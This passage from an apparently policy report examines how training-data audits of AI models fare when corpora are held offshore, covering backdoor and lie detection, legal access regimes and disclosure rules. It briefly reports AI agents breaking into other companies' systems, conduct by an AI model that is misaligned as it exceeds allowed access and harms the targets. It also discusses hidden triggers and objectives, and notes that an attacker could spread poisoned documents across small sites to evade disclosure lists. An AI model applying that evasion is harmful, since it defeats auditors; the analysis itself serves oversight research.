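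Triggers that vary are even harder to find. An attacker might use a writing style or a combination of circumstances instead of a fixed phrase, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that such triggers remain difficult to detect. Although finding a backdoor is valuable evidence, a clean scan doesn't show that the model has none.

### What internal access adds

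Goyal and colleagues used simulated audits to compare the value of access, queries and computing power. They also tested how well an auditor could tell when a language model was lying, by training small lie detectors on four open models with different amounts of information. A detector that saw none of the model's internal activity achieved an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges. A detector that saw one layer of that activity reached 0.92 with 100 exchanges and 0.98 with 3,000.

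The advantage largely disappeared when the detector was tested on kinds of lies it had not been trained on. With full access and the most examples, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar problem may therefore gain much less from internal access than the best results suggest.

Goyal and colleagues leave access to training data for later work. Such access was part of the auditing game mentioned earlier, in which a team with the weights and the data found a model's hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not. Anthropic researchers described the game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

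The successful team might have found the objective by reading the training documents that instilled it, or by studying the weights alone. Researchers would need to compare a team that had only the weights with a team that had the same weights and the corpus. The answer matters for offshoring because a developer can give auditors in London a copy of its weights while keeping the corpus in country B.

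Weights preserve some traces of earlier training. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a small language model, one on 1,000 harmful examples and then on safe answers, and the other only on safe answers. Both versions refused harmful requests about equally often, but the version first trained on harmful examples generally had more harmful concepts in its internal activity. It also began complying sooner when the researchers trained both versions on further harmful examples.

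The difference was small. Even at the points in the model where it was largest, the researchers found an average of about 0.1 extra harmful words among the 20 they read out at each point. They could see the difference because they had a second version of the model, without the harmful training, to compare it with. An auditor of a commercial model rarely has such a version, and even a clear trace would not identify the documents responsible. If the model had picked up the trait through subliminal learning, those documents might not look harmful.

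Auditors can't count on internal access either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

The table below shows what an auditor can usually learn at each level of access. It assumes that the files in the last column are the ones the developer trained on, which the auditor would have to establish separately.

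| Audit question | Queries only | Weights as well | Weights, corpus and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use this text? | Sometimes, if the model repeats a long, distinctive passage | More often, because the auditor can measure tiny probabilities | Usually, by searching for it |
| Did the developer exclude it? | No | No | Yes for exact copies, less reliably for reworded ones |
| Is there a hidden trigger? | Only if the auditor happens to type it | Sometimes, but a clean scan proves little | More often, especially if a clue from the weights narrows the search |
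| Why does the model behave this way? | Rarely; queries show what it does | Partly, from its internal activity | Better, by tracing likely source documents, though proof may require retraining |

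## Does moving data offshore make audits harder?

Moving data offshore makes an audit harder only if it takes away access that the auditor had or could have demanded. Auditors currently have very little access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, and that developers decide how much access to give. Most evaluators test a model through the same public interface that customers use.

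Even proposals for better access treat training data as an exceptional request. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and would give evaluators a detailed breakdown of the training data only at the highest level, which goes beyond what the paper considers the current state of the art. Evaluators also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute and the testing organization Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team could search an already indexed corpus but read only a tiny sample of it.

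Companies tell the public little about their data either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Five of its questions concern the training data itself, including its size, its languages and whether outsiders can access it. The companies averaged 15% on these, and eight scored zero. They averaged 31% on disclosing how they acquired the data.

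The index covers nine American companies and four others: AI21 Labs in Israel, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Both groups averaged 31% on data acquisition, which suggests that location may not have a large effect on openness. On the five questions about the data itself, the American companies averaged 18% and the others 10%, but without IBM, which scored 100%, the American average would have been about 8%. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research center behind the index, attributes the American companies' higher overall scores to what they disclose about the use and impact of their models.

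This comparison is rough because the groups are small and a company may keep its data far from its headquarters. Still, a company's choices seem to matter more than its home country. IBM answered every question about its data, while Midjourney, another American company, answered none.

Location could still affect an audit in five ways. It could put data beyond the reach of regulators and courts, or bring it under a foreign law that bans handing it over. It could leave the only records with a contractor abroad. It could also change whether the developer has to delete the corpus, and whether an auditor can lawfully handle it.

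### What regulators and courts can demand

The EU AI Act's investigative powers apply to whoever provides the model, wherever the data is. The Commission can ask the provider for the documentation the Act requires and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The required documentation covers the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider obtained and filtered it. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

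If the answers are insufficient, or if the EU's AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists access through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out detailed rules, under which access can also include the weights, the servers that host the model and everything the provider's own employees can reach.

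None of these texts names the training corpus. A provider could argue that the corpus was used to make the model but is not part of it. The Commission could reply that some employees can open the corpus, so employee-level access includes it. By contrast, Article 74 of the Act, on high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, explicitly gives national authorities full access to training datasets where they need it.

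This uncertainty affects a corpus in Munich as much as one in Tokyo. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials enter a data center, so in both cities the Commission depends on the provider's cooperation and the threat of a fine.

The Commission has already used its powers on foreign companies. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it could begin enforcing these rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

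Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the content of training data when it enforces the rule on public summaries, although it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. This is a policy choice, and it would be the same wherever the data were stored.

In American courts, a party to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", a process called discovery. An American developer controls its files on rented servers in Japan as much as the files in its own building, so it must hand over relevant files from either place.

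The Supreme Court considered foreign documents in *Aérospatiale*, a 1987 case about a French-built plane that crashed in Iowa. The injured people sued the two state-owned French manufacturers and asked for documents. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence through foreign authorities, and that French law made it a crime to respond directly. The Court held that the treaty was optional and that American courts could order the documents despite the French law.

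Location still matters somewhat under *Aérospatiale*. Judges weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether the plaintiff can get it another way, and how the order would affect both countries' interests. A developer could therefore resist a request a little more easily if it collected the corpus abroad than if it assembled the corpus in California and then moved it.

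Discovery in lawsuits has probably given outsiders their deepest access yet to commercial training data. In the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched training data on machines OpenAI had set up for them. But someone has to sue first, and the judge limits the search to what is relevant to the claim. Courts also usually forbid the plaintiff's experts to use confidential material outside the case, so an expert who found a poisoned document might not be free to tell a safety agency.

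These powers are much weaker against a company that has no staff, assets or customers in the country, because it can ignore fines and court orders. A developer that moves only its data offshore and keeps selling in Europe and the United States therefore gains little protection.

### Laws against giving data to foreign authorities

Location matters most clearly under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. An American developer that kept its corpus in Shanghai would face a ban that would not apply if the corpus were in California. For a serious violation, a company can be fined up to five million yuan, roughly $700,000, and lose its business license.

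Article 36 may not cover a private auditor hired by the developer, although other Chinese rules restrict exports of personal and "important" data. The European Commission, which can impose fines, probably counts as a law enforcement agency under Article 36. A developer could then face a fine in Europe for withholding data or a penalty in China for supplying it.

*Aérospatiale* allows an American court to order the developer to produce the data anyway. Judges often consider how likely the foreign government is to punish the company for complying. French authorities have rarely enforced the law at issue in *Aérospatiale*. China is more likely to carry out its threat, and the punishment would fall partly on the developer's employees in Shanghai.

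Countries with permissive copyright rules generally don't have these blocking laws. Neither Japan nor Singapore seems to have a general ban like China's Article 36, and China has not settled the copyright question. A developer looking for permission to copy therefore has no particular reason to choose a country that would block an audit.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. Almost any web corpus contains personal data, so a developer that moved its corpus from California to Germany could gain an argument against handing it to an American plaintiff, even though German copyright law is arguably stricter.

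The wording of Article 36 is good evidence that a blocking law could stop an audit, but there seems to be no published case of this happening. This isn't surprising, since auditors rarely get as far as asking for training data.

### Contractors and dataset compilers

The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92, like the AI Act's copyright duties, cover only model providers, not the contractors that scrape websites or compile datasets for them. Yet a contractor may hold the only record of which pages it downloaded, when, and from which address. If it delivers only cleaned text, the provider may be unable to tell an auditor where a suspicious document came from.

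The AI Act leaves out a scraping firm in Paris as well as one in Singapore, so offshoring does not cause this gap. But investigators have other ways to get records from a local firm. In an American lawsuit, for example, a party can subpoena records from a company that is not part of the case if the court has jurisdiction over that company. The court usually has no jurisdiction over a foreign company with no American presence.

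The plaintiff would then have to ask the foreign country's authorities for help, which can take many months. Many members of the Hague Evidence Convention refuse or limit pretrial requests for documents, and Japan never joined the treaty. If another court needed logs from the three scraping firms that Reddit sued, it could order the firm in Texas to produce its logs, but it might get nothing from the firms in Lithuania and Russia.

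A developer can solve much of this problem in its contract. If the contract gives it a right to the contractor's crawl logs, an American court will usually treat the logs as under the developer's control, wherever they are stored. If it bought a finished dataset without that right, it may have no logs to hand over. A developer that preferred not to know where its data came from could choose to leave the right out.

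Auditors can sometimes reconstruct missing records from public ones. If the contractor took its pages from Common Crawl, anyone can look up the pages' addresses and dates in the archive's public index. This does not work for pages that the contractor collected itself.

### When copyright law leads to deletion

A developer may delete its training corpus before an auditor arrives, and copyright law can give it a reason to do so. Quintais quotes the EU's two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which have different rules on keeping copies. Under Article 3, a research organization may keep its copies securely for scientific research, including "the verification of research results". Article 4, which commercial developers rely on, lets them keep copies only "for as long as is necessary" for the mining. German law explicitly requires the developer to delete copies that it no longer needs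 for mining.

An auditor might ask for the training corpus two years after a model's release. A university could have kept it so that others could check its results, but a company that had finished mining would have no clear permission to store millions of copied articles for a future audit. The company could argue that it still needed them to train its next model or investigate faults in the current one. No court seems to have decided how long keeping the copies remains "necessary". A cautious lawyer might recommend deleting them, which would give a developer with something to hide a defensible reason to do so.

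The AI Act requires a foreign provider's representative in the EU to keep the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but it does not require anyone to keep the training corpus. A description of the data could therefore remain on file a decade after the data is deleted.

A developer that deletes copied works to comply with copyright law can still keep their web addresses, the download dates and a digital fingerprint of each file. Auditors could compare the fingerprints with those of known abuse images, or check whether a particular file was in the corpus. But they can't use fingerprints to find a poisoned document that nobody has identified yet, and the original web pages may have changed or disappeared, as many of those linked in LAION-5B had.

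Developers also delete data in places without such a rule. OpenAI told an American court that in 2022 it deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3 because it no longer used them. Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to destroy the pirated files it downloaded. Parties to an American lawsuit must preserve relevant data during the case, but a settlement can then require them to destroy it.

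Moving data offshore could help auditors, because a developer could keep its corpus for later checks with less legal risk in Japan or Singapore than in Germany. Japan's Article 30-4 limits use to what is necessary but has no separate rule on deletion, and Singapore's section 244 sets no time limit. It is unknown whether developers actually keep more data in these countries.

### The auditor's own legal risk

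An auditor who takes a copy of a corpus also copies every protected work in it. In the EU, searching those works with software is text and data mining, so Article 4 may allow it. Article 4 does not cover works whose owners have opted out, and it probably does not cover pirated books. In the UK, a university that built a corpus under section 29A could not give it to a private auditor without the copyright owners' permission.

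Officials have more protection than private auditors. UK law exempts copying for court proceedings and statutory inquiries. EU law lets member states create exceptions for public security and administrative proceedings.

An auditor could avoid much of the copyright risk by working where the corpus is. If an auditor from London flew to Tokyo and searched the files there, any copying would happen in Japan, where Article 30-4 permits data analysis. The auditor could then take home notes and a few short extracts. Auditing a corpus in Tokyo might therefore carry less copyright risk than auditing one in London, although the trip would add cost and delay.

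Choosing where to keep the data helps much less with illegal images, because most countries ban possession of child sexual abuse material. Thiel's team at Stanford relied on a Canadian organization to view its matches, so working across a border helped that audit. An auditor might be unable to do the same work on a corpus in a country where no organization has permission to view the images and the law forbids sending them abroad.

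Auditors who only query a model can also get into trouble, for example by breaking a company's terms of use to test its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which would protect good-faith researchers who follow established practices. Such protections would be useful even if no training data moved offshore. But an American safe harbor would not stop a prosecutor in another country from charging an auditor who had worked there.

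### Could permissive laws make developers more open?

Offshoring might also make audits easier by reducing developers' fear of being sued. A developer that has copied books illegally, or may have done so, has a strong reason not to publish a list of them. If it copied them in a country where this was clearly legal, publishing the list would carry much less legal risk.

There is good evidence that openness about training data can lead to lawsuits. Meta listed the sources of its first Llama model in February 2023, including Books3, and the writers in *Kadrey v. Meta* cited that list in their July complaint. For Llama 2, released later that month, Meta described the data only as a mix from publicly available sources. LAION's openness also allowed Kneschke to find his photograph in its dataset and sue.

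It is harder to show that lawsuits caused the secrecy. Llama 2 came out less than two weeks after the complaint, so if legal risk explains the vaguer description, Meta must have anticipated that risk. Meta may also have wanted to keep useful information from competitors. Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright litigation has given developers an incentive to be opaque. Wan and colleagues agree, but point out that such general pressures can't explain why IBM disclosed so much more than other companies.

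The best-known open corpora mostly come from outside the countries with permissive laws, which suggests that permissive law does not lead to openness. American non-profits made The Pile and Dolma 3, and LAION is German. FineWeb comes from Hugging Face, a company with offices in New York and Paris. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) highlights a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. In Japan, a group led by the National Institute of Informatics has also published much of the training data for its LLM-jp models.

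Most of these organizations are non-profits or public bodies, which want others to use their data and have little reason to hide it from competitors. Developers who release a model's weights usually do not release its training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases, and none included all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

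This is a weak test, though. Japan and Singapore have fewer large developers than the United States, so they would produce fewer open corpora even if their developers were unusually open. The transparency index did not score any company from either country. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would follow a developer that moved, or compare what one company disclosed about models it trained under different copyright laws.

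A permissive country's law also offers less protection to a developer that sells abroad. Suppose a company in Tokyo published a list of French articles it had copied despite their owners' opt-outs. The company would probably be safe from a copyright claim in Japan, but the EU's AI Office might use the list to argue that it lacked a proper copyright policy. The company might also want to protect trade secrets or personal information. Permissive law removes one reason for secrecy but doesn't give developers a reason to disclose, so any effect on openness is likely to be modest.

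### Which effects have the best evidence?

The table ranks the five possible effects by how strong the evidence is that location itself makes audits harder.

| Possible effect | Does location make audits harder? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against giving data to foreign authorities | Yes, in countries that have them | Clear legal text, but no known case involving a corpus |
| Records held by contractors | Partly; the AI Act leaves contractors out everywhere, but courts can reach local ones more easily | Clear legal rules and an alleged cross-border trade in scraped data, but no known failed audit |
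| Auditor's own legal risk | Sometimes, and it can also make audits easier | Legal text, and one audit in which a foreign partner helped |
| Reach of regulators and courts | Very little, if the developer still does business in the market | A Supreme Court ruling, and EU requests to companies on three continents |
| Deletion of the corpus | Probably not; moving may help preserve data | Legal text, and examples of deletion in the United States |

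The hypothetical developer's decision to train in country B makes almost no difference to the safety official in London. The UK has no comparable AI law that would let the official demand the corpus, even if the servers were in London. The official needs the developer's agreement wherever the data is held, and a willing developer could search the files in country B from its California office.

The European Commission has more power, because the developer sells in the EU. It can ask about the data and demand access to the model, but it might have to argue that this access includes the corpus. An American court could order the developer to produce the files if someone sued. If country B were Japan, no general ban would stop the developer from transferring the files to either of them. If it were China, the developer would need the Chinese authorities' approval before handing anything over.

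The contractor's crawl logs in country A could be harder to get than the corpus. The Commission's powers over model providers would not reach the contractor, and an ordinary American subpoena would reach it only if it had a presence in the United States. If the contract gave the developer no right to the logs, and the cleaned corpus no longer contained web addresses, an investigator could not pick out the documents from a suspicious forum. They would have to sample the whole corpus and read millions of documents instead of a few hundred.

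## Do disclosure laws tied to market access survive offshoring?

A market-access rule applies to models offered in a country, wherever they were trained. The EU and California both have disclosure rules of this kind, so moving a corpus abroad does little to escape them. Companies in the United States, Europe and China have all published descriptions of their training data under the EU's rule. But the descriptions are so general that an auditor could rarely use them to find dangerous or poisoned documents.

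### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. This duty applies to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market, even if the model's weights are free to download. Scholars disagree about whether the copyright policy required by the same article covers training outside the EU, but the summary requirement doesn't raise that problem because it governs only what providers must tell the public.

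The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a standard form that providers must use. The form begins with the names of the provider, the model and any earlier model that the provider modified. The provider then ticks a size range for each type of data. The top range for text is above 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so corpora of 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall in the same range. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed exact figures, and criticizes the ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The provider also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the latest collection date.

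The main part of the form covers the sources of the data, and the detail it requires varies a lot.

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets, a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
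| Pages scraped by the provider or on its behalf | Names and behavior of the crawlers, collection dates, kinds of website, and a list of the main domains |
| Users | Whether the provider trained on their data, and which products it came from |
| Output of other AI models | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise some information about them |
| Anything else | A description in words |

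A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. For scraped pages, the provider must list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. A small company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that the form doesn't specify whether to rank domains separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or all together.

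In the last part, the provider need only describe in general terms how it respected opt-outs and what it did to remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The form has no field for where the provider copied the data, stored it or trained the model, so a reader can't tell from a summary whether the provider went jurisdiction shopping.

A developer can also affect how much it must disclose by choosing how it buys data. If it hires a contractor to scrape the web, the scraping counts as done on the developer's behalf wherever the contractor is located, and the developer must list the main domains. If it buys a finished private dataset that the public doesn't know about, it need only describe the contents in general terms.

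### What companies have published

Most large developers published no summary of their training content until the European Commission could fine them. Since August 2025, developers have had to publish one when they put a model on the market, though they have until August 2027 for models already on sale by then. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model's release.

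The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by August 7, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Only one came from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By early December the lab had found 80, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also listed DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Between those dates, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, some of them to companies in Asia. The timing is good evidence that companies training outside Europe take the duty seriously, though it doesn't prove that the requests caused the filings. The lab still lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but lack one, most of them from American and European companies.

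The lab grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. The grades don't follow geography closely. A Swiss public consortium outside the EU got an A and an A+ for its Apertus model, while Tencent got a C+ and a C, slightly better than OpenAI's C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek-V4 got two D+ grades, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did worse, with a D and an F. The grades measure only the quality of the summaries, because the lab can't check the summaries against the training corpora.

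OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how a developer can fill in almost every field and reveal little. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of website, including "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites", rather than actual domains. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl. For private third-party datasets, it mentions data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". On illegal content, it describes measures that "may include" automated filtering and matching against fingerprints of known files, which leaves open whether it used them for this model.

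OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab reviewed the summaries in August and found none that listed the websites the provider had crawled. It also found that the illegal content section of xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material. This doesn't show that xAI took none, but a regulator could reasonably ask about it first.

The summaries could be much more useful to auditors with one small addition, the names of the dated versions of Common Crawl's archive that the developer used. The lab found that most providers don't name them. If they did, anyone could search those versions for a suspicious website without asking the developer. Finding a page would show only that it was available to the developer, whose filters might have removed it.

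The field on synthetic data is already somewhat useful. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra. If one of them turned out to have a harmful trait, an auditor would know to test whether the newer model had picked it up. But OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it does not name.

### What regulators can see

Providers must disclose more to regulators than to the public. Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider must keep and give the AI Office on request. It covers the provenance, collection and filtering of the training data, the number of data points, and the provider's measures to detect unsuitable sources. Openly licensed models are exempt from this documentation unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

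These documents could help an auditor look for dangerous content, because they should show whether the developer checked for it and how. For instance, they could show that a company scanned its images for known abuse material but never looked for planted text. But they are the developer's own description of its corpus, not a copy or an index.

Offshoring makes little difference to this duty, because a foreign provider's representative in the EU must keep the documentation. OpenAI and Google name their subsidiaries in Dublin as the providers of their models, so the Commission can send its questions there no matter where the companies trained the models.

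Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could matter more for data held abroad than any form, because an engineer in a foreign data center may know about a problem that the company left out of its documents.

The Commission has not yet announced a fine over a training data summary. It won't audit the data itself, but it can check whether providers filled in the form correctly. Those checks could still produce better answers, because an official doesn't need to open the corpus to see that a provider has listed types of website in a field for domain names. The Act's reach is more contested in other areas. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and that lawyers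 disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish training data documentation on their websites before making a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians", even if the system is free (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 3111*). The duty depends on where the users are, so a company that trained its model in Malaysia must publish the same documentation as one that trained in San Francisco. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

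The law lists twelve topics for a "high-level summary" of the datasets:

- their sources or owners
- how they serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain
- what types of data points these are
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
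- how the developer cleaned or processed them, and why
- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

None of these questions is about illegal or dangerous content. The question about data cleaning comes closest, since a developer might mention a safety filter there. The question about sources could help an auditor if developers answered it by naming datasets.

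OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems in under 300 words. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. It says OpenAI uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain", which describes almost any large corpus, and cleans the data with "a variety of techniques". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's topics under numbered headings but is similarly general, listing its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

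OpenAI's disclosures in California and the EU appear to conflict. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates its crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. OpenAI may have counted pages that someone else saved earlier, although the EU form has a separate field for public archives such as Common Crawl. An outsider can't resolve this, but a regulator could ask OpenAI to explain.

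AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition, and that the state's justice department has asked for money to do so.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also considers the law too vague. In its view, even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

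California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which governments can require more easily than other speech. It also says that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

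California's best defense is that high-level descriptions reveal no trade secrets, which is also a reason to doubt that the law helps auditors. If the state wins on that argument, developers can keep publishing descriptions like OpenAI's. Auditors would learn more if the state required developers to name datasets and websites, but that would strengthen xAI's trade secret claim.

Several researchers and advocacy groups support the law because undisclosed training data "can conceal" illegal material, among other problems, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). But a summary as general as OpenAI's would also conceal such material. A win for xAI could still threaten other laws. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that the company's arguments would also call into question two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New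 York's RAISE Act.

### China's corpus standard

China goes further than the EU or California by requiring inspection of the training corpus's contents. The main text is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which sets security requirements for generative AI services and has been in force since November 2025. It replaced a 2024 technical document with similar thresholds.

Developers must first check each source, and may not train on it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must then test random samples of the whole corpus. People read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must pass. Software, such as keyword searches and classifiers, checks at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

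The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Some of them, such as violence and discrimination, would also concern auditors outside China, but much of the list serves political censorship. A corpus that passes this check may therefore not be safe by the standards of other countries.

The provider does the checking itself or hires an evaluator, then submits the results when it registers its service. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to decide whether to approve registrations. They do not routinely search the corpus themselves, so a provider that chose a favorable sample might not be caught.

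China's rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and the authorities can block a foreign service that breaks them. A company that trained abroad would therefore have to test its corpus before registering. Under the 2024 document, companies that build on someone else's model were also supposed to choose one already registered. Leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so there is little evidence of how the authorities would treat a corpus held in another country.

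### Japan's voluntary code

Japan's Principles Code of August 2026, which covers transparency and intellectual property in generative AI, is not binding. The December 2025 draft covered foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan. It followed a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company either follows a principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

The draft asked developers to publish an outline of their training data and crawlers, and to answer specific questions from people preparing a legal claim, such as whether the training data included a given web address. A copyright owner would learn more from that answer than from OpenAI's European summary. The answer would also help a safety official with a suspicious address, but the draft gave the right to ask only to people preparing a legal claim. A developer can also decline to answer and explain why, wherever its data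 is.

### Presuming use and listing works

Some legislators want to stop developers from benefiting when they reveal too little. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) in the Gemini case illustrates the problem, because the publisher could not access the records that could have shown whether Google trained on its articles.

A presumption of use would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025, a court would presume that a developer had used a work if some evidence, such as the model's output, made this plausible. The developer could then try to prove otherwise. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to call for changes to copyright rules (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026), including a presumption of use. Its resolution does not bind the Commission, which was still consulting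 on AI and copyright until November 3 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

Such a presumption would help with secrecy but only partly with offshoring. A French court might presume that a developer had copied a novel, but if the copying happened in Japan, French copyright law still wouldn't cover it. France would also need a rule that attaches liability to selling the model there.

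A presumption that a developer trained on a work could help safety auditors indirectly. A developer that has to prove it didn't use a novel needs a complete, searchable record of its corpus, which an auditor could also search for other material. A developer that had deleted its corpus would struggle to prove it hadn't used the novel. But nobody is likely to sue over poisoned pages, so the presumption probably wouldn't force a developer to explain them.

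As introduced in February 2025, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) proposed letting copyright owners request a list of their works that a developer had used, and sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer failed to respond. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI urged lawmakers not to require developers to tell owners whether their works were in the training data.

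The main practical objection is that nobody can produce a complete list of works and their owners. Most web pages do not name a copyright owner, one page can contain several people's works, and there is no complete register of works to check against. Developers make owners even harder to identify when they delete authors' names while cleaning the text.

That objection is strong against listing works by owner but weak against listing documents by web address. LAION published almost six billion links with its image dataset, so a list of that size is possible. A developer could also build a search index and answer requests one at a time, without identifying every owner in advance. The Commission's notice similarly recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

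Even a list made under a court's supervision can be doubtful. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, published over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The magazines' owners could challenge the number because they knew how many issues existed, but a safety official does not know how many poisoned documents exist.

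### Would the 250 documents come to light?

The hypothetical developer sells in the EU and California, so both disclosure laws apply to it even though it collected its data in country A and trained in country B. Suppose again that all 250 poisoned documents came from one forum, which supplied 20,000 of the corpus's one billion documents.

A complete EU summary would probably list the forum. At most 50,000 domains can each supply 20,000 documents to a corpus of a billion, so if the corpus draws on at least 500,000 domains and the forum's documents are of roughly average length, the forum must be in the top 10% that the summary covers. But with ten million domains, the list would have a million names, and nothing would mark the forum as suspicious. If the developer counted as a small company, it would list only 1,000 domains and might well leave the forum out. An attacker could also spread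 the documents over 250 small websites, most of which would probably fall below the cutoff for listing.

The list would therefore help only an official who already suspected the forum. From a summary like the one for GPT-6 Astra, even that official would learn only that the developer had crawled "community" sites.

The Annex XI documentation could show that the developer never checked for planted text, but it would not identify any documents. The AI Office could then use its power to request additional information about the forum. This is the most promising route to the poisoned documents under these laws, but it depends on a tip and on officials asking the right question. The safety official in London has no power to make the request.

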